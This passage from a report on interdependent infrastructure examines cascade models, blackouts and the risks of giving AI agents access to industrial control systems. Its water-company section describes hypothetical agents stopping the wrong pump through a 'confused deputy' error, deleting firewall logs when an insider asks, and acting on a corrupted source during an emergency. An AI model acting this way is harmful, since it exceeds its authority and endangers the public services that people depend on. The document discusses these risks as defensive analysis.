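*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks with the same number of nodes, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station powers one computer, and that computer controls the station, so if either fails, the other fails too. In the model, a node also fails if it is cut off from the largest surviving cluster in its own network.

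Under these two rules together, a failure can pass back and forth between the power and data networks. In an invented example, station 1 fails in a system of eight stations and eight computers, numbered in pairs. Power lines connect stations 1–2, 1–6, 3–6, 4–5, 4–7, 6–7 and 7–8. Data links connect computers 1–7, 2–3, 2–6, 3–4, 5–6, 6–7 and 7–8.

| Round | What fails | Why | Working pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
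| Start | Station 1 and computer 1 | The first failure | 7 |
| 1 | Station 2, then computer 2 | Station 2's only line went to station 1 | 6 |
| 2 | Computers 3 and 4, then stations 3 and 4 | Their only route to the other computers ran through computer 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Station 5, then computer 5 | Station 5's only line went to station 4 | 3 |

The failure stops there because stations 6, 7 and 8 are still connected to one another, and so are their computers. If the stations had not needed the computers, losing station 1 would have cut off only station 2.

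For very large networks with random links, Buldyrev and colleagues could calculate the outcome. Let k be the average number of links per node, x the fraction of nodes left in one network, and g the fraction of those that belong to its largest cluster. Then

g = 1 − e^(−kxg)

and the fraction still working is x × g. Suppose k is 4 and half the pairs fail at random. In the first round x is 0.5 and g is about 0.80, so 40 per cent of the pairs still work. In each later round, x is the original 0.5 multiplied by the previous round's g, because the damage in one network removes nodes from the other. The working fraction falls to 25 per cent in the second round and 13 per cent in the third. In the fourth, x is only 0.2, too few nodes to form a large cluster, and nothing works.

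If 70 per cent of the pairs had survived the first failure, about 56 per cent would have kept working. The threshold for collapse is a surviving share of 2.4554/k, or 61 per cent when k is 4. About 31 per cent of the pairs end up working if the share is just above that threshold, and almost none do if it is just below. In a single network with the same k, the large cluster shrinks gradually and disappears only when 25 per cent of the nodes remain. The sudden collapse in the paired networks is alarming because operators whose networks had survived one failure could lose almost everything in a slightly larger one.

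In the model, connecting networks also reverses the effect of hubs, which are nodes with very many links. In a single network, hubs are known to make random failures less harmful, because most failures miss them and they hold the rest together. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, and it then fails as easily as that node.

The sudden collapse depends heavily on how many nodes need a partner in the other network. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a version of the model in which some nodes can work alone, such as computers with emergency power. When 80 per cent of the nodes in each network depended on the other network, the collapse was still sudden. When only 10 per cent did, the networks declined gradually, much as a single network would. In this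 model, enough backup power can therefore prevent a sudden collapse without cutting any connections between the networks.

### When a neighbour can absorb the overload

In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, connections between networks can only do harm because they transmit only failures. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied connections that can also carry load away from a strained network.

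The study used a sandpile model, in which grains of sand stand for load. Grains fall at random on the nodes of a network. When a node has more grains than it can hold, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. A few grains disappear along the way, so the sand doesn't build up forever. Most of these cascades are small, but a few topple much of the network.

Brummitt and colleagues then joined two such networks by giving each node a chance of having a link to the other network. When they raised that chance from 0.0005 to 0.075 (from one node in 2,000 to about one in 13), the risk that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by 70 per cent, because the neighbouring network absorbed some of the excess load.

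Adding still more links raised the risk again, because the neighbour's cascades could enter more easily and each new link let the networks hold more load, which made cascades larger. Brummitt and colleagues found a similar pattern using the layouts of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 943 nodes in total and only eight links between them.

At the number of links that minimised a network's own large cascades, small cascades were more common than in isolation, and the largest cascades across both networks together were bigger. Two grid companies could each make a sensible decision to connect and still increase the risk of a blackout covering both their areas. If the networks differed in capacity or load, the best number of links was also different for each, so at most one could have its best number.

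The Texas blackout of 2021 fits the first half of this result, since ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, could import far less power than its better-connected neighbours. But ERCOT and its neighbours all run power grids. A bank cannot take over part of a power company's load, so a link between them would not provide the relief that links provided in the sandpile model. The model applies more naturally to two hauliers that share lorries, or two payment networks that can carry each other's traffic.

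### When a connection helps operators respond

When a line in a real power grid trips, its power shifts to every parallel route, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away rather than next to the first. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) included this effect in a simulation of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers, in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*.

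The researchers made some nodes fail at random, calculated the new power flows and rebalanced supply and demand in any part of the grid that had split off. A control centre then collected measurements through a communications network and sent commands to reduce the strain, such as cutting demand at particular places. After that, the simulation disconnected the most overloaded line and began again, for up to 30 simulated minutes. They judged the result by the chance that the grid would still serve at least half its original demand.

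They ran three versions, which differed in what happened when power or communications failed:

| Version | If a place loses power | If a place loses communications | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications keep working | The control centre loses contact with it | Grid more robust |
| Intermediate | The chance of losing communications grows with the share of demand lost there | The control centre loses contact with it | Grid more robust, but less so than in the ideal version |
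| Vulnerable | Communications may fail | Its generators and customers disconnect at once | Grid more fragile |

Only the vulnerable version resembles Buldyrev and colleagues' model, and Korkali and colleagues considered that version far from normal engineering practice. Grid operators mostly use private communications networks with batteries. If a substation loses contact with the control room, its equipment usually keeps running, but staff can no longer monitor or adjust it remotely.

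This is good evidence that links need not make a grid more fragile, but it has two limits that matter for AI. The communications network in the simulation serves the grid operator, so the results are about control within one sector, not links between, for example, an electricity company and a bank. The control centre also always chooses the best available commands, so the simulation leaves out errors such as misreading a measurement or sending a command to the wrong substation.

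### The Italian blackout of 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues opened their paper with the blackout in Italy on 28 September 2003. They wrote that power station shutdowns disabled parts of an internet communications network, which made more power stations fail. Other researchers have often used the blackout to illustrate the same feedback loop.

The official *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, gives a different account. At 3:01 a.m. a heavily loaded Swiss line tripped after current jumped from it to a tree. A second Swiss line then became overloaded. It could withstand the overload for only about 15 minutes, but the Swiss operators did not know this. Ten minutes after the first failure, they phoned Rome and asked for a 300 MW cut in imports. The cut took another ten minutes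 and was not enough. At 3:25 the second line also tripped after contact with a tree.

Within about 12 seconds, Italy had lost its other connections to the European grid and the imports that had been meeting about a quarter of its demand. Relays cut off pumps and customers to slow the fall in frequency, but power stations were also disconnecting, for reasons including low frequency and overheated exhaust gases. The grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

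No communications network failed in this sequence of events. The phone worked, but the operators asked for too little, too late. The relays that shed load respond to the local frequency, so they needed no message from Rome. In *The Italian 2003 blackout*, Berizzi (2004) likewise blames the loss of imports and insufficient load shedding. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, disagreed with UCTE about the underlying cause and criticised the Italian operator's slow response, but that dispute was about how people ran the lines.

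Buldyrev and colleagues' account of the loop cites *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), which simulated how failures on the Italian grid would affect GARR, an internet network for research. The simulation switched off a GARR node when the power level nearby fell too low. This covers the step from power to communications, but only in simulation, and GARR did not run the grid. Buldyrev and colleagues' map of the cascade is also a simulation. It starts with the loss of one Italian power station and assumes that each internet server depended on the nearest power station. Havlin and colleagues, some of whom worked on the Buldyrev paper, call the same map a "cartoon" of a typical cascade.

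Communications did fail later, while staff were restoring power. At 6:31 a.m., about three hours after the collapse, the control centre in Rome lost all data from the areas around Florence and north of Rome because a telecoms company's network was down. The data returned at 1:17 p.m. The failure later spread to Naples and Palermo. UCTE doesn't say why the network failed, but its backup batteries could plausibly have run out after three hours.

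UCTE thought that losing the first two areas had little effect on how long restoration took, but that the later losses made it harder to coordinate work in the centre and south. Faults in remote switching also slowed the work, and crews had to travel to some substations and operate them by hand. The last customers got their power back after more than 18 hours.

So the official record supports a weaker loop, in which a blackout probably disabled communications and this made the blackout last longer. Korkali and colleagues also distinguish a longer blackout from a wider one. The incident records contain few loops of any kind, and the feedback between gas and electricity in Texas is better documented than the loop in Italy.

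### Data centres and the grid

AI services run in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. The grid increasingly depends on data centres too, because it has to balance supply and demand at every moment. A sudden fall in demand can be as disruptive as losing a power station.

On 10 July 2024 a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed in Northern Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centres. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, relays correctly disconnected the faulty line, then tried several times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the line caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

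Many data centres count such dips and, typically after three in a minute, switch to their own backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. The grid's frequency and voltage rose, but not dangerously, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it.

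Each rule made sense on its own. The relays' rule was meant to restore a line quickly, and the data centres' rule was meant to protect their computers from an unreliable supply. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the two. Both rules were simple, and neither involved AI. Their combined effect still surprised the grid's operators, who had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of so much demand.

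A similar event in the same area removed about 1,500 MW of demand in February 2025, according to PJM. A much larger one followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure made protective equipment disconnect a line and about 2,970 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power. That pushed up the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Dominion, the local electricity company, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two drops. PJM's total demand fell by nearly 4 per cent, and its operators brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes.

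The first wave was a common-mode failure, since many sites reacted the same way to one voltage dip. The second was a propagated failure, in which the grid disturbed the data centres, which disturbed the grid in turn, and the grid then disturbed more data centres. The second wave was a little over a third the size of the first, and no third wave followed. But the size of each wave depends on the voltage at which sites disconnect, so a larger first wave could produce a proportionally larger second one. High voltage can do serious harm, as it did in the Spanish blackout of 2025.

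In Havlin and colleagues' version of the theory, backup power weakens the dependence between two networks and makes collapse less likely. In Virginia it protected the data centres, but switching to it disturbed the grid. Data centres could keep that protection and avoid this disturbance if they stayed connected through brief voltage dips and used their generators only in real power cuts. The US energy regulator has ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for these sites, but PJM does not expect the rules on tolerating such dips before 2027.

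NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) covers similar losses of demand at cryptocurrency mines. Neither NERC nor PJM says how much of the lost data-centre demand in Virginia came from AI, and a site that stored photographs could have reacted in the same way. The grid needed those sites as steady customers, and there is no sign that it needed the computing done there, so this loop is mainly a physical dependency. It would also become a cyber dependency if the grid's operators came to rely on the AI models running at those sites.

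### Restarting a grid with a remote model

Buldyrev and colleagues' loop would be more realistic if staff needed an AI model in a distant data centre to restore power after a blackout, since the model would itself depend on the grid. The electricity tools described earlier do not do this job, but an operator might want one that did, because restoring the Italian transmission grid took more than 3,600 switching operations.

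Most power stations need electricity from outside before they can start. Italy's plan for restoring power began with 24 hydroelectric and gas-turbine units that could start without it. Each fed a planned path of lines towards larger stations, and staff added customers gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. A model might help staff choose another path if a generator failed to start, which happened several times that day.

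Running the model somewhere the blackout doesn't reach protects its electricity supply but makes it more dependent on communications. If Italy's operators had used a model in Germany during the 2003 blackout, its data centre would have had power all day. But from 6:31 a.m. it would have received no measurements from Florence or northern Rome, because the telecoms network in Italy had failed. The model could then have stopped giving advice about those areas, or given advice based on old data, which might have been worse.

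The harm from this would depend on whether staff can manage without the model. Suppose they can restore power in 12 hours with it and 20 hours without it. If they lose it after six hours, the remaining half of the work takes another ten, for a total of 16 hours. That is still four hours less than if they had never had the model. This is close to Korkali and colleagues' intermediate version, where a link that sometimes fails is still worth having.

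But if the staff have lost the skills or the written plans to work without the model, restoration stops after six hours and can't resume until the telecoms network is repaired, which may itself need the power that staff are trying to restore. This can happen even if the model makes no errors. In the Italian plan, crews at substations could carry out the first stages even without communications, and an operator that adopted a model could keep that ability. It could check this with a drill in which somebody disconnects the model halfway through. A smaller copy of the model in the control room would also help, provided it could work from whatever measurements still arrived.

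### How well the models fit AI

AI systems share some features with each of these models. If a substation or payment system stopped whenever its agent became unavailable, the agent would create the kind of dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues assumed. Tools such as HyperQ and Genie don't create it, because the grid keeps running without them. Agents can also move load between companies, as in the sandpile model, for example by giving a haulier's excess deliveries to a competitor. An agent that spots an overload and reduces demand in time would act like the control centre in Korkali and colleagues' model.

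Buldyrev and colleagues paired each station with its own computer, but thousands of companies may depend on one AI model, and most of them don't depend on one another's agents. In such a network, the chance that the shared supplier will fail matters much more than the chance that many randomly chosen nodes will fail together. A regulator therefore can't use Buldyrev and colleagues' threshold to decide how many companies may safely use the same model. The beta-factor calculation is crude, but it fits that question better.

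Errors also spread differently from sand. In the sandpile model, a node that passes on its load no longer has it, and the total load never grows as it moves. A company that passes on a false power warning still has it, and the warning can reach 100 companies. Adding recipients doesn't dilute the error, so the benefit that Brummitt and colleagues found from a moderate number of links has no equivalent for bad information. More links could still help if some recipients noticed the mistake and reported it.

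The three models' most important omission is a component that keeps working but gives wrong instructions. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model a node either works or fails, and in the sandpile model it either topples or stands. Korkali and colleagues' simulation comes closest to representing an AI system that controls a grid, but its control centre never makes a mistake. Researchers could give the control centre an error rate and find the rate at which extra links stop helping.

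A rough calculation suggests how strict that limit might be. Suppose a grid has one major disturbance a year that would cause a blackout, and an agent with access to the whole network prevents half of these, or one blackout every two years. If the agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, and each serious error causes a blackout of the same size, it must make fewer than one such error in 200,000 decisions to do more good than harm. If it acts only in emergencies and makes 100 decisions a year, the limit is one in 200. An agent that adjusts the grid all day would therefore have to be 1,000 times more reliable per decision than one used only in emergencies.

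## Do the boundaries in industrial control standards hold when an AI agent needs access?

An agent can't stop a pump or open a breaker it can't reach. Engineers have built boundaries around such equipment for decades, but according to premise 5, these will not stop agents' errors. The boundaries work best with programs that do one fixed job and need data from one place. An agent is useful mainly because it combines information from many places, so the people who install it will want to open several boundaries at once.

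### Levels, zones and conduits

The Purdue model arranges an industrial company's equipment in levels, from sensors at the bottom to office computers at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses the model to show where AI is already used or might be used.

| Level | Equipment | Example at a waterworks | AI use |
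|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Reservoir gauge, pump motor | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Pump controller | Small models that spot odd readings |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operators' SCADA screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a site | Database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Work orders, billing, email | Language models and agents |

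CISA says that predictive models trained on sensor data are typical at levels 0 to 3, and that language models are typical at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the lower levels. If every company kept to this pattern, no language-model agent could send a command to a pump. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 therefore matters most for general-purpose agents.

The levels don't determine which machines may communicate. Many operators use the IEC 62443 standards for that, and within the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) explains how to divide a system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with the same security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connects two or more zones and has its own security requirements.

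The company first lists its equipment, draws the outer edge of the system and finds every access point. It estimates the worst harm a compromise of the system could cause, then divides the system into zones. Business computers and control equipment must go in separate zones. Safety equipment also gets its own zone. Where that is impossible, the company treats the whole shared zone as safety-related. The standard also covers separate zones for wireless devices, maintenance laptops and anything that connects over an outside network.

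If the worst case is more than the company will tolerate, it studies each zone and conduit in detail, considering the threats, weak points, existing protection and remaining risk. It sets a target security level for each one, writes down the requirements and asks the managers responsible for the plant to approve them.

The security levels run from 0 to 4. According to Trend Micro, level 0 has no requirements, level 1 protects against accidental violations, and level 4 protects against sophisticated, deliberate attacks. Higher levels mostly make it harder for an intruder to get in. An agent with a valid login already has access, so raising a zone's target from 2 to 4 might do little about the agent's mistakes.

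### Electronic perimeters and one-way links

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are compulsory for North American electricity companies and require an electronic security perimeter around important control systems. Traffic may cross the perimeter only at an access point. MRO, one of the regional bodies that audit compliance, explains in *Defining Electronic Access Points and Related Inbound Outbound Access Permissions* that an access point is a single interface, not the whole device.

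The perimeter blocks all communication by default, and the company permits only what it needs, according to the summary in The Art of Service's *NERC CIP NERCCIP-3*. Staff who log in from outside must connect through an intermediate machine, use encryption and provide more than one proof of identity. The company must also manage its vendors' remote access. At lower-risk sites the rules are lighter, and the company decides which connections are necessary.

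These rules don't fit agents well. NERC's glossary has defined interactive remote access as access that a person starts, and has excluded routine traffic between systems. An agent that logs in, looks around and decides what to do next behaves more like a person, but it might count as a system. The rules also apply only to the electricity sector, so a water company doesn't have to follow them. NERC's *CIP-005-8*, a later version of the perimeter standard, covers power station and transmission companies, and local distributors that own certain equipment, such as lines used to restart the grid.

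A one-way link, often called a data diode, blocks all incoming messages, whereas firewalls and electronic perimeters let some in. In a common type, a transmitter inside the control network sends light along a fibre to a receiver outside. There is no return fibre, and a software error can't add one. The disadvantage is that the sender can't tell whether the data arrived, because an acknowledgement would need a way back.

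### An agent at a water company

Suppose a water company supplies a town from a reservoir at Mill Road that holds 10,000 cubic metres. The town uses an average of 500 cubic metres an hour. The pumps use 300 kW and deliver 1,000 cubic metres an hour, so they run for 12 hours a day. Electricity costs 10p per kilowatt-hour for eight hours at night and 25p the rest of the time.

Pumps that respond only to the reservoir level run for about four cheap hours and eight expensive ones a day, which costs £720. Running them for all eight cheap hours and only four expensive ones would cost £540, a saving of £180. An ordinary timer could achieve most of that saving if prices followed the same pattern every day. CISA recommends checking whether established technology would do the job before choosing AI. An agent becomes worth considering if prices change daily and pumps are often out of service for repairs.

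To plan the pumping, the agent has to read the reservoir level, the flow and the state of each pump, all of which are in the control zone. It also needs work orders from the business zone, and prices and weather forecasts from the internet. Its model runs in the vendor's data centre, which IEC would class as an external network, one that connects to the system but isn't part of it.

The agent has one login for the database of past readings and another for work orders, both read-only. If the company wants the agent to act as well as plan, the agent needs a third login that can start and stop pumps. It does not need to change the chlorine dose, and it should not be able to interfere with the float switch that starts a standby pump when the reservoir falls to 4,000 cubic metres.

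### How one agent joins two zones

Suppose a firewall blocks all traffic between a work-order system and the pumps, but an AI agent has access to both. A contractor files a work order to turn off pump 3 at Hill Road while he replaces a seal. The agent mistakes Hill Road for Mill Road and stops the wrong pump. Neither boundary failed, because the agent had permission to read the order and stop the pump, but the contractor's order stopped a pump even though he had no access to the control system.

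Security specialists call this a "confused deputy". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the agencies' guidance of May 2026, uses the term for cases where a user with few privileges gets an agent to do something the user couldn't do directly. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to them. The contractor at Hill Road, unlike this insider, meant no harm and only wanted to replace a seal.

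The same document recommends using separate agents for different functions, with strict controls where one hands work to another. At the water company, one agent could read the work orders and fill in a short form giving the site, the pump and the hours. A second agent could act on the form but would never see the contractor's text. This would keep stray instructions from reaching the second agent, but the first could still write "Mill Road" on the form, so somebody in the control room would still have to check it.

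An agent could also connect the control zones of two companies. Suppose the vendor runs one agent for the water company and the local electricity distributor, with logins for both. Each company's zone drawing shows the vendor as an external network but doesn't show the other company. Both companies could follow the standard carefully and approve their own conduit to the vendor, yet nobody would have assessed the path between the two control rooms.

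### Why a valid command can still be wrong

Some industrial firewalls check the content of a message as well as its sender. They can allow only commands that set the speed of certain pumps to between 0 and 100 per cent. Stopping the pump at Mill Road means setting its speed to 0, so the firewall allows that command.

Stopping the pump does no immediate harm when the reservoir holds 9,000 cubic metres, enough to supply the town for 18 hours, but the same command is a mistake at 4,500 with the evening peak approaching. To distinguish the two cases, the firewall would need the water level, the expected demand and the maintenance schedule, which would make it a second control system. It would also need to track how often commands are sent, because a large motor can overheat if it starts thirty times in an hour, even though each start is a valid command.

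Permissions can also outlast the reason for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that a check made only when an agent starts up can miss what it does later. The water company might let its agent stop pumps for planned maintenance, then find it still stopping them when no maintenance is planned. Checking before every command would help, but only if the checking software had the maintenance plan.

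The best evidence that valid commands can defeat a boundary is a 2015 attack in Ukraine. On 23 December, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors. They had entered the office networks through infected emails and had stolen staff logins, which they used to reach the control systems. Then they opened breakers with the companies' own software. An agent's mistake would probably be less thorough than the attack, but the breakers would respond to its commands in the same way.

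At Mill Road, the float switch would probably keep the town supplied with water. If the reservoir held 7,000 cubic metres when the pump stopped, it would fall to 4,000 in six hours, and the switch would start the standby pump. The switch responds only to the water level, so the agent's commands cannot affect it. Devices like this are a strong reason to doubt premise 5, though each protects only against a danger that an engineer anticipated.

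### Four ways to give the agent access

The company doesn't have to choose between full access and none. It could use any of four designs, or combine them.

| Design | Benefit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| One-way export to an outside model | The company can use a large, current model, and no command can come back | Staff act on a bad plan |
| Advice only | Staff see a plan on their control room screens and make the decision | Staff approve a bad plan without checking it |
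| Commands within a safe range | Pumping follows prices without waiting for staff | Mistakes inside the range, perhaps at many sites at once |
| A model inside the zone | The agent works without the internet or the vendor | An outdated model, with wide access if nobody limits its commands |

CISA prefers something close to the first design. It recommends pushing data out of the control network, so that the AI system never has a standing connection into it, and sending data to business networks one way only. At the water company, the outside model would send its pumping plan to the office, and an operator would type it into the control system, which might take ten minutes a day. The operator could spot an absurd plan but might miss one that was slightly wrong.

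Putting the advice directly on the operators' screens saves typing, but it also gives text a route into the control room. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case at an electricity company where an assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendors' notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator with little time accepts it because it looks like the normal procedure. An ordinary error in a manual could have the same effect.

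Advice is safest when staff have time to consider it. A pumping plan for 23:00 can be ready by 20:00, and a bad one takes hours to do damage. If staff who approve one plan a day can capture 90 per cent of the £180 saving, giving the agent direct control would add only £18 a day. The sums would be different for a battery that has to respond to the grid within seconds, because no human could approve each command. Pressure to give agents direct control is likely to be strongest in such fast systems, where there is also the least time to correct mistakes.

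In the third design, the pump controller accepts the agent's commands only while the reservoir holds between 5,000 and 9,500 cubic metres, and allows each pump no more than six starts a day. Outside those limits, the old automatic control takes over. An agent's mistake could still leave the reservoir at 5,000 on an evening when it would normally hold 9,000. Nobody would go short of water that night, but if a power cut followed, the town would have ten hours' supply instead of 18.

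An operating range that is safe for one company may be unsafe when many companies act at once. Suppose 300 pumping stations, each using 1 MW, have agents built on the same model, and the agents all choose to start pumping in the same minute. Every command is within its local limits, yet the grid suddenly has to supply another 300 MW. The Virginia data centres also caused a problem collectively, a sudden drop in demand, when each followed a reasonable rule and they all disconnected together.

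A model inside the control zone would keep working if the company lost its internet connection. CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on site without continuous internet access. Somebody would have to bring in updates, perhaps on a laptop that needs its own zone. The model would often be out of date, but a faulty update would be less likely to reach every company on the same day. Moving the model inside wouldn't limit its authority, though. A model in the control zone with a login for every pump could do more harm than an outside one that only receives data, so this design also needs a safe range.

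### What the government guidance asks for

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also say that logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from a person's, and that staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses.

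That document doesn't forbid AI from controlling equipment. Where AI changes control logic, it calls for safety limits, readings from other sensors or points where a person can intervene. It also warns that problems can grow before operators notice them.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is stricter. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. A person should approve any high-impact action, and the agent must not decide which actions need approval. Each agent should have its own identity and only the privileges it needs, and should prove its identity again before every privileged action. This guidance is mainly about office computing and refers readers to the December document for the governance of AI in OT.

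With a safe range, a float switch and an operator watching, the water company's agent fits the December advice reasonably well, but it could fail the May guidance. To meet that guidance, the company would have to argue that stopping a town's water pumps is a low-risk task. It might argue that the safe range makes the risk low, but neither document clearly settles whether that is enough.

Neither document is binding. The December guidance describes any action taken under it as voluntary. WaterISAC passed it on to American water utilities the day after publication, in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, argues in HSToday that the US government should set compulsory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure. These would include isolation that limits the damage from a compromised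 agent, a human override and logs of everything the agent does.

### Thirty careful companies with the same model

These standards and guidance documents mostly help one operator contain trouble within its own systems, and do far less about a fault that many operators share. IEC starts from one organisation's control system and notes that each organisation has its own tolerance for risk. Klaver and Luiijf similarly observe that operators' risk assessments mainly serve the operator's own objectives and profits, within the limits of the law.

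Suppose 30 water companies each accept the risk of losing supply for a day once in 20 years. If their failures are independent, usually only one company will fail at a time, and its neighbours can lend tankers and repair crews. If every failure comes from a model they all use, all 30 will fail on the same day and no neighbour will have a tanker to spare, even though the figure in each company's risk assessment is the same.

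Thapa and colleagues likewise warn that a compromise in the AI supply chain could create a common-mode risk across otherwise independent organisations. Zones don't prevent this, because each company brings the model in through a conduit it has approved.

The boundaries still help limit the damage when agents fail. A float switch works whether one company's agent has failed or all 30 have. A company that can return to conventional automation can keep pumping while the vendor repairs the model. CISA also wants vendors to tell customers when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice, which could warn all 30 companies at once. But neither guidance document recommends that a company find out whether its neighbours depend on the same model.

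*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* suggests using a second agent as a safeguard to check new tasks against company policy. That agent may run on the same model as the first, so it could have the same fault.

### Would correct zones already rule this out?

Engineers who work with these standards can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that an agent with logins in both the business and control zones is itself a path between them. A competent assessor would treat it as one, ask why the agent needs to stop pumps, and might well refuse it the third login. The same goes for an agent that serves two companies. On this view, the Hill Road mistake came from applying the standard badly, and AI does not make the standard obsolete.

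The reply is largely right about commands. An operator can prevent most of the ways one agent might damage its equipment by using one-way export, or by limiting commands and keeping independent trips. These measures do less about bad information, since a false power forecast can come through an approved conduit in the correct format, and they do almost nothing about errors in a shared model. Premise 5 is therefore too strong for commands, but more plausible for errors in shared data and models.

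The reply also overstates how strict the IEC standard is. When the remaining risk is higher than a company would like, its managers can reduce, transfer or accept it. A company could draw every zone correctly and still approve the third login to save on electricity.

The assessor may never learn of some connections. CISA notes that vendors now sell OT devices with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. A company that replaces a pump controller could add a new conduit without realising it. CISA advises operators to make vendors disclose such features and to keep the ability to switch them off.

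The largest uncertainty is how often operators apply the standards correctly, and no representative figure exists. Consultants who inspect industrial networks sometimes report how many had poorly separated zones, but their clients may have more problems than most companies, or take security more seriously. MRO wrote its explanation of access points after audits showed a need for better understanding of how it monitors them. This suggests some confusion even where the rules are compulsory, but it does not show how many perimeters were faulty.

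Some operators miss much simpler precautions. In November 2023, attackers took over an internet-accessible controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies found that the attackers had probably exploited similar weaknesses, including default passwords, at several water companies. Staff at Aliquippa switched to manual operation, and the water kept flowing.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. Even if 95 per cent had correct zones, about 2,500 would not. Small companies may be the last to buy agents, or the most tempted by a vendor that offers to run everything for them.

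Electricity would be the easiest sector to measure, because NERC's rules are compulsory and auditors already inspect the perimeters. Those auditors could count how many companies have an agent with logins on both sides of a perimeter, and how many of those agents appear in the company's own records.

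## What happens when one city centre or digital twin covers several sectors?

Zones and one-way links keep control systems apart, but some governments have joined several services in one place. An operations centre is a room or platform from which staff watch several city services and sometimes direct them. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system. Its owners update it with data from that system and use it for prediction or control. Both bring together the kind of information whose absence did harm in Texas and in the 2003 blackout. They could also easily give one AI agent access to more than one sector.

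### Four steps from watching to commanding

How a mistake can travel through such a platform depends on what the services share:

1. Shared display: everyone sees the same information, but each service interprets it and acts for itself.
2. Shared prediction: the platform also forecasts what will happen, such as which streets will flood.
3. Shared advice: the platform recommends what each service should do.
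4. Shared command: the platform, or someone using it, operates equipment in more than one service.

Only shared command lets a mistaken instruction go straight to another service's equipment. The other steps can still cause several services to make the same mistake, because those services all rely on one source.

### Three operations centres

Rio de Janeiro opened its operations centre in 2010, after floods and landslides killed dozens of people in the city. By 2013 it had 400 staff, and police, firefighters and public utilities shared shifts watching 900 cameras, according to the World Bank (2013). It had more than 4,000 cameras when the city hosted the G20 summit in 2024. *Urban resilience in major events*, a case study of the summit, lists the agencies permanently at the operations desk, including the city's traffic, health and cleaning departments, the metro, train and bus operators,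 and the state's police and fire services. It lists no electricity or telephone company.

The centre mostly acts through other people, which puts Rio on step 2. When its staff notice something suspicious on camera, they contact the Municipal Guard or the security agencies, according to Rio City Hall. During the summit, the centre supplied maps, camera images and forecasts, while a separate committee made the security decisions.

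Hangzhou's City Brain, which Alibaba's cloud business built, has more direct control. It draws on data from 26 urban management systems, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* (2018). It also tracks available parking spaces near hospitals and lets patients at 252 medical institutions pay once for a whole stay, according to the government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020).

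The traffic police have let City Brain control some traffic lights, according to the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post. According to Beijing Review's *Free Flowing*, by December 2019 it controlled half the lights at expressway entrances and reassessed them every two minutes. That could mean 720 adjustments a day at each entrance, too many for staff to approve one by one. The police can presumably take back that control, and an officer at a junction can direct traffic by hand. City Brain uses data from several services but is known to operate equipment in only one, so it is partly on step 4.

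India's Smart Cities Mission has set up integrated command and control centres in 100 cities, including Prayagraj, which hosts the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu festival. For the 2025 festival, about 2,700 cameras fed the Prayagraj centre, and software estimated crowd density from more than 300 of them. Staff also monitored traffic and parking. They could put messages on electronic road signs, but only officers on the ground could move a crowd, and those officers took orders from senior police and administrators. The centre was on step 1, though it had some automatic warnings that belong on step 2.

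### Two digital twins

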